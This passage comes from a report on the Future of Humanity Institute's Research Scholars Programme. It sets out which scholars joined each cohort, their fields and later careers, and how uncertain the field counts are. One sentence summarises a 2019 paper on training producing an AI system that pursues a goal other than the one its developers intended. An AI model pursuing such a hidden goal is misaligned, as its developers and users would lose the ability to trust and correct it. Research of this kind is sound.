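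The scholars' next steps can't reliably fill the gaps, because RSP existed partly to help people change direction. After two years, a scholar's next job could reflect an interest that began at FHI, or simply which employer had a vacancy. Acharya's new employer was almost certainly Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, although FHI got the name slightly wrong. Someone who goes to work there may well have studied AI governance beforehand, but the job doesn't establish that. Daniel's move into managing the programme doesn't show what he had researched, and a master's in economics could lead to any of FHI's fields or none.

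What a scholar did next is even weaker evidence of what FHI recruited them to do, because FHI did not hold scholars to the projects in their applications. For Nelson and van Merwijk, publications from their time on the programme point to the same field as their next jobs. There is no such check for Acharya or Tierney.

### Scholars who joined later

No similar announcement has been found for the second cohort. The best starting point is a list of scholars' work on the Future of Humanity Institute's programme page. FHI called the list "incomplete-by-design" and said it leaned towards public work. It names fifteen research pieces with scholars among their authors, including a COVID-19 paper with nineteen authors, but does not say which authors were scholars.

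Some of the scholars are easy to identify. Lukas Finnveden and Jennifer Lin each wrote pieces on the list alone, so both must have been scholars. Toby Newberry's only co-author was Toby Ord, who had worked at FHI since long before RSP existed, so Newberry must have been the scholar. CERN's short profile *Cremer, Carla Zoe* calls Cremer a research scholar.

Their start dates are harder to establish. FHI lists one of Finnveden's pieces under 2020, and a paper by Cremer won a prize at a workshop that year. The third cohort was not due until spring 2021, and neither is named among the scholars who left in 2020, so both probably belonged to the second cohort. The listed work by Lin and Newberry dates from 2021. They were probably in the second cohort too, but could have been early arrivals in the third.

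| Scholar | Cohort | Background | Main field on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla Zoe Cremer | Second (probable) | Research award from LMU, apparently the Munich university | AI governance |
| Lukas Finnveden | Second (probable) | Computer science degree from KTH in Stockholm | AI safety |
| Jennifer Lin | Second (less certain) | Unknown | AI safety |
| Toby Newberry | Second (less certain) | Unknown | Macrostrategy |
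| Fin Moorhouse | Unknown, perhaps third | Philosophy degree from Cambridge | Several fields |
| Luca Righetti | Unknown, perhaps third | Economics degree from Cambridge | Unknown |
| Elise Bohan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Cremer was due to begin a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford in autumn 2021 on an FHI DPhil scholarship. Finnveden later became a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, according to *Lukas Finnveden*, a profile by the research organisation Forethought.

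CJLPA's author profile, *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, lists both as research scholars. Moorhouse assisted Ord and wrote about effective altruism. He also worked on the governance of outer space and on policy with the United Nations, according to Longview's *Fin Moorhouse*, though it is unclear from that profile how much of this he did at FHI. He later joined Longview Philanthropy and then Forethought, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*. Righetti had worked on climate change with the Oxford Martin School.

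FHI's list includes nothing by either of them. That would fit a start in 2021, but the list leaves out many scholars' work. If they did start that year, at least part of the third cohort arrived despite the hiring freeze. There is even less evidence for Bohan. Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute*, a page on a longevity website, describes her as a senior research scholar but gives no dates or field.

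Jan Kulveit may also have been a scholar. He has a doctorate in physics and worked at FHI on macrostrategy and AI alignment, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile lists him as a research fellow, which was a different post from research scholar. But FHI says that research scholars co-wrote the COVID-19 paper, on which he is the last author, and that scholars advised the Czech government on its pandemic response, as he did. FHI could have been referring to a colleague in both cases, so he is not in the counts.

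### What the fields meant in practice

In AI safety, van Merwijk and four co-authors wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in 2019. They considered what might happen if training produced an AI system that pursued a different goal from the one its developers had trained it towards. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden asked how well larger language models might do if existing trends continued. FHI's safety researchers would have been interested in both, although the second is closer to forecasting.

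Scholars in AI governance wrote for several audiences. Cremer and Jess Whittlestone looked for early warning signs of important changes in AI, so that institutions could respond in time. Prunkl helped write a guide for computer scientists submitting papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had begun asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. One scholar, possibly one already mentioned, advised the Mexican government on its national AI strategy.

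Nelson's biosecurity work was mostly about policy. In 2019 Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues sent evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry into how the government dealt with infectious diseases and bioweapons, including natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. During the pandemic, Nelson and Lewis (2020) argued in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* that Britain should prepare not only for another natural outbreak but also for accidents and attacks, which could do even more harm. They wrote as members of FHI's biosecurity group, and FHI did not include the proposal in its list of scholars' work. Nelson may have written it after moving to her new post.

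In macrostrategy, Daniel wrote with Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg about three layers of defence against human extinction: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and making sure some people survive. Newberry and Ord worked on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. They developed the idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems.

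Some scholars' work covered more than one field. Nelson and John O'Brien wrote about risks from combining AI with biotechnology, which could count as biosecurity or AI governance. One anonymous scholar told Hadshar they were studying two questions about transformative AI and, separately, atomically precise manufacturing, the idea of building objects atom by atom. FHI did not expect scholars to specialise, and Hadshar said many were still exploring.

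### Differences in age and experience

One scholar told Hadshar in anonymous comments that they had often noticed differences in age or research experience within the cohort. This may reflect the scholars' varied backgrounds. Among those named, Finnveden had a bachelor's degree, Nelson was finishing a doctorate, and Daniel had spent two years at an organisation in Berlin. Cotton-Barratt said that several scholars had had careers elsewhere and that RSP complemented this experience. Another respondent compared the group's openness with their experience of the corporate world. Nobody gave ages or years of experience, so the size of the differences is unknown.

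Like the philosopher who missed having senior colleagues in the same subject, a scholar from another discipline sometimes felt isolated, and thought this would be common among people who hoped to go deep into a narrow subject. A third scholar mostly wrote code and blog posts and organised projects, and found this work rather separate from the rest of FHI's. Isolation therefore seems to have had as much to do with the variety of the scholars' interests as with the small number of philosophers.

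According to Hadshar, most scholars in August 2020 were doing something closer to academic research, while a few concentrated on policy. Others taught, developed software or organised events, and many did not fit any category. She did not compare this mix with that of 2018.

### Comparing the cohorts

The counts below place all eight named leavers in the first cohort and the four probable later scholars in the second.

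| Main field | First cohort (9 started) | Second cohort (10 started) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2 | 2 |
| AI governance | 1 | 1 |
| Biosecurity | 1 | 0 |
| Macrostrategy | 1 | 1 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown field or unidentified scholar | 3 | 6 |

On this basis, eight of the nine scholars in the first cohort are identified, and four of the ten in the second. The third cohort was meant to have about eight places, but it has no confirmed names and at most a few possible ones.

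Among scholars whose field is known, the share working on AI rises from three out of six in the first cohort to three out of four in the second. But FHI announced the first cohort's scholars because they were leaving, whatever they had worked on, while the second cohort's scholars are known mainly through their publications. AI safety researchers often post their ideas online, whereas biosecurity researchers sometimes withhold details that could help an attacker, so a second-cohort scholar who spent two years on confidential biosecurity work could easily be missing from the count.

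Too many scholars' fields are unknown to tell whether the apparent rise in the share working mainly on AI was real. Between three and six of the nine scholars in the first cohort (33 to 67 per cent) worked mainly on AI, depending on the three whose fields are unknown. In the second cohort, between three and nine of the ten did (30 to 90 per cent). The share could therefore have risen sharply, fallen sharply or stayed the same. Several of the classifications are also only probable, and reclassifying one person into or out of AI changes a cohort's share by 10 or 11 percentage points.

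Publications are a worse measure of the balance of fields than the number of scholars in each, because one person can skew such a short list. Biosecurity accounts for two of the four pieces that FHI lists under 2019 and none of the four under 2021. Nelson is an author of all four biosecurity pieces on the full list, and she left the programme in 2020, so the whole change could come from her move to another job in the same building.

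Even a complete list of scholars might not settle whether the balance of fields changed, because the cohorts were so small that only a very large change would be convincing. Suppose the list showed one biosecurity scholar in the first cohort and five in the second, a rise from 11 to 50 per cent. If six biosecurity scholars were divided between the cohorts at random, the first would still receive one or none about 9 per cent of the time.

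### What might have altered the mix

The COVID-19 pandemic began while both cohorts were at FHI, and it changed what some scholars worked on. Scholars co-wrote a study in *Science* of how well measures other than drugs and vaccines had reduced transmission in 41 countries. FHI also credits them with EpidemicForecasting.org, which combined epidemic models with human forecasts and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day at its peak. Scholars would have been doing much more pandemic work in mid-2020 than a year earlier, without any change in how FHI recruited.

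Selection could also have influenced the mix of fields, but there is no sign that FHI reserved places for particular ones. It wanted applicants with broad interests, and selecting on that basis could have changed the balance from year to year unintentionally.

Specialists could also join the Future of Humanity Institute through direct hiring. In autumn 2020 its AI governance team advertised posts at several grades, with a deadline of 19 October, five weeks after RSP's. The most junior grade required only a first degree and evidence of research potential. Applicants outlined one research idea, and shortlisted applicants wrote a 1,000-word proposal on a single question. This process suited someone who had already settled on AI governance better than RSP's application did, with its lists of questions and two contrasting projects. FHI's biotechnology team was recruiting at the same grades with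 the same deadline.

These advertisements could have drawn specialists in both fields away from the third cohort. But people could also have applied to both RSP and a team, and it is unclear whether either team appointed anyone before the freeze. FHI's teams had hired researchers directly before 2020, so direct hiring may have affected the earlier cohorts as well. The number of AI governance researchers on RSP is a poor measure of FHI's interest in the subject, since its governance team became the largest in the institute.

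Formal credentials seem to matter more in biosecurity than in FHI's other fields, which may have kept some life scientists away. The forum user who raised this with Cotton-Barratt had hesitated to recommend RSP to people considering a PhD, but mostly spoke to people in the United States. Cotton-Barratt, who said he was no expert on biosecurity careers, did not find the concern decisive. He added that people could join RSP after a doctorate, and that some jobs might not require one.

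Gregory Lewis, who worked on biosecurity at FHI, agreed with him and added that some people had studied for higher degrees while on the programme. FHI allowed this only in unusual circumstances. Nelson, the only confirmed biosecurity scholar, was probably one of these people, since she was already completing her DPhil when she left. Her case shows that a scholar could do both, but she did not give up a doctorate to join the programme. FHI published no count of applicants by field, so there is no way to tell how many life scientists decided to do a PhD instead.
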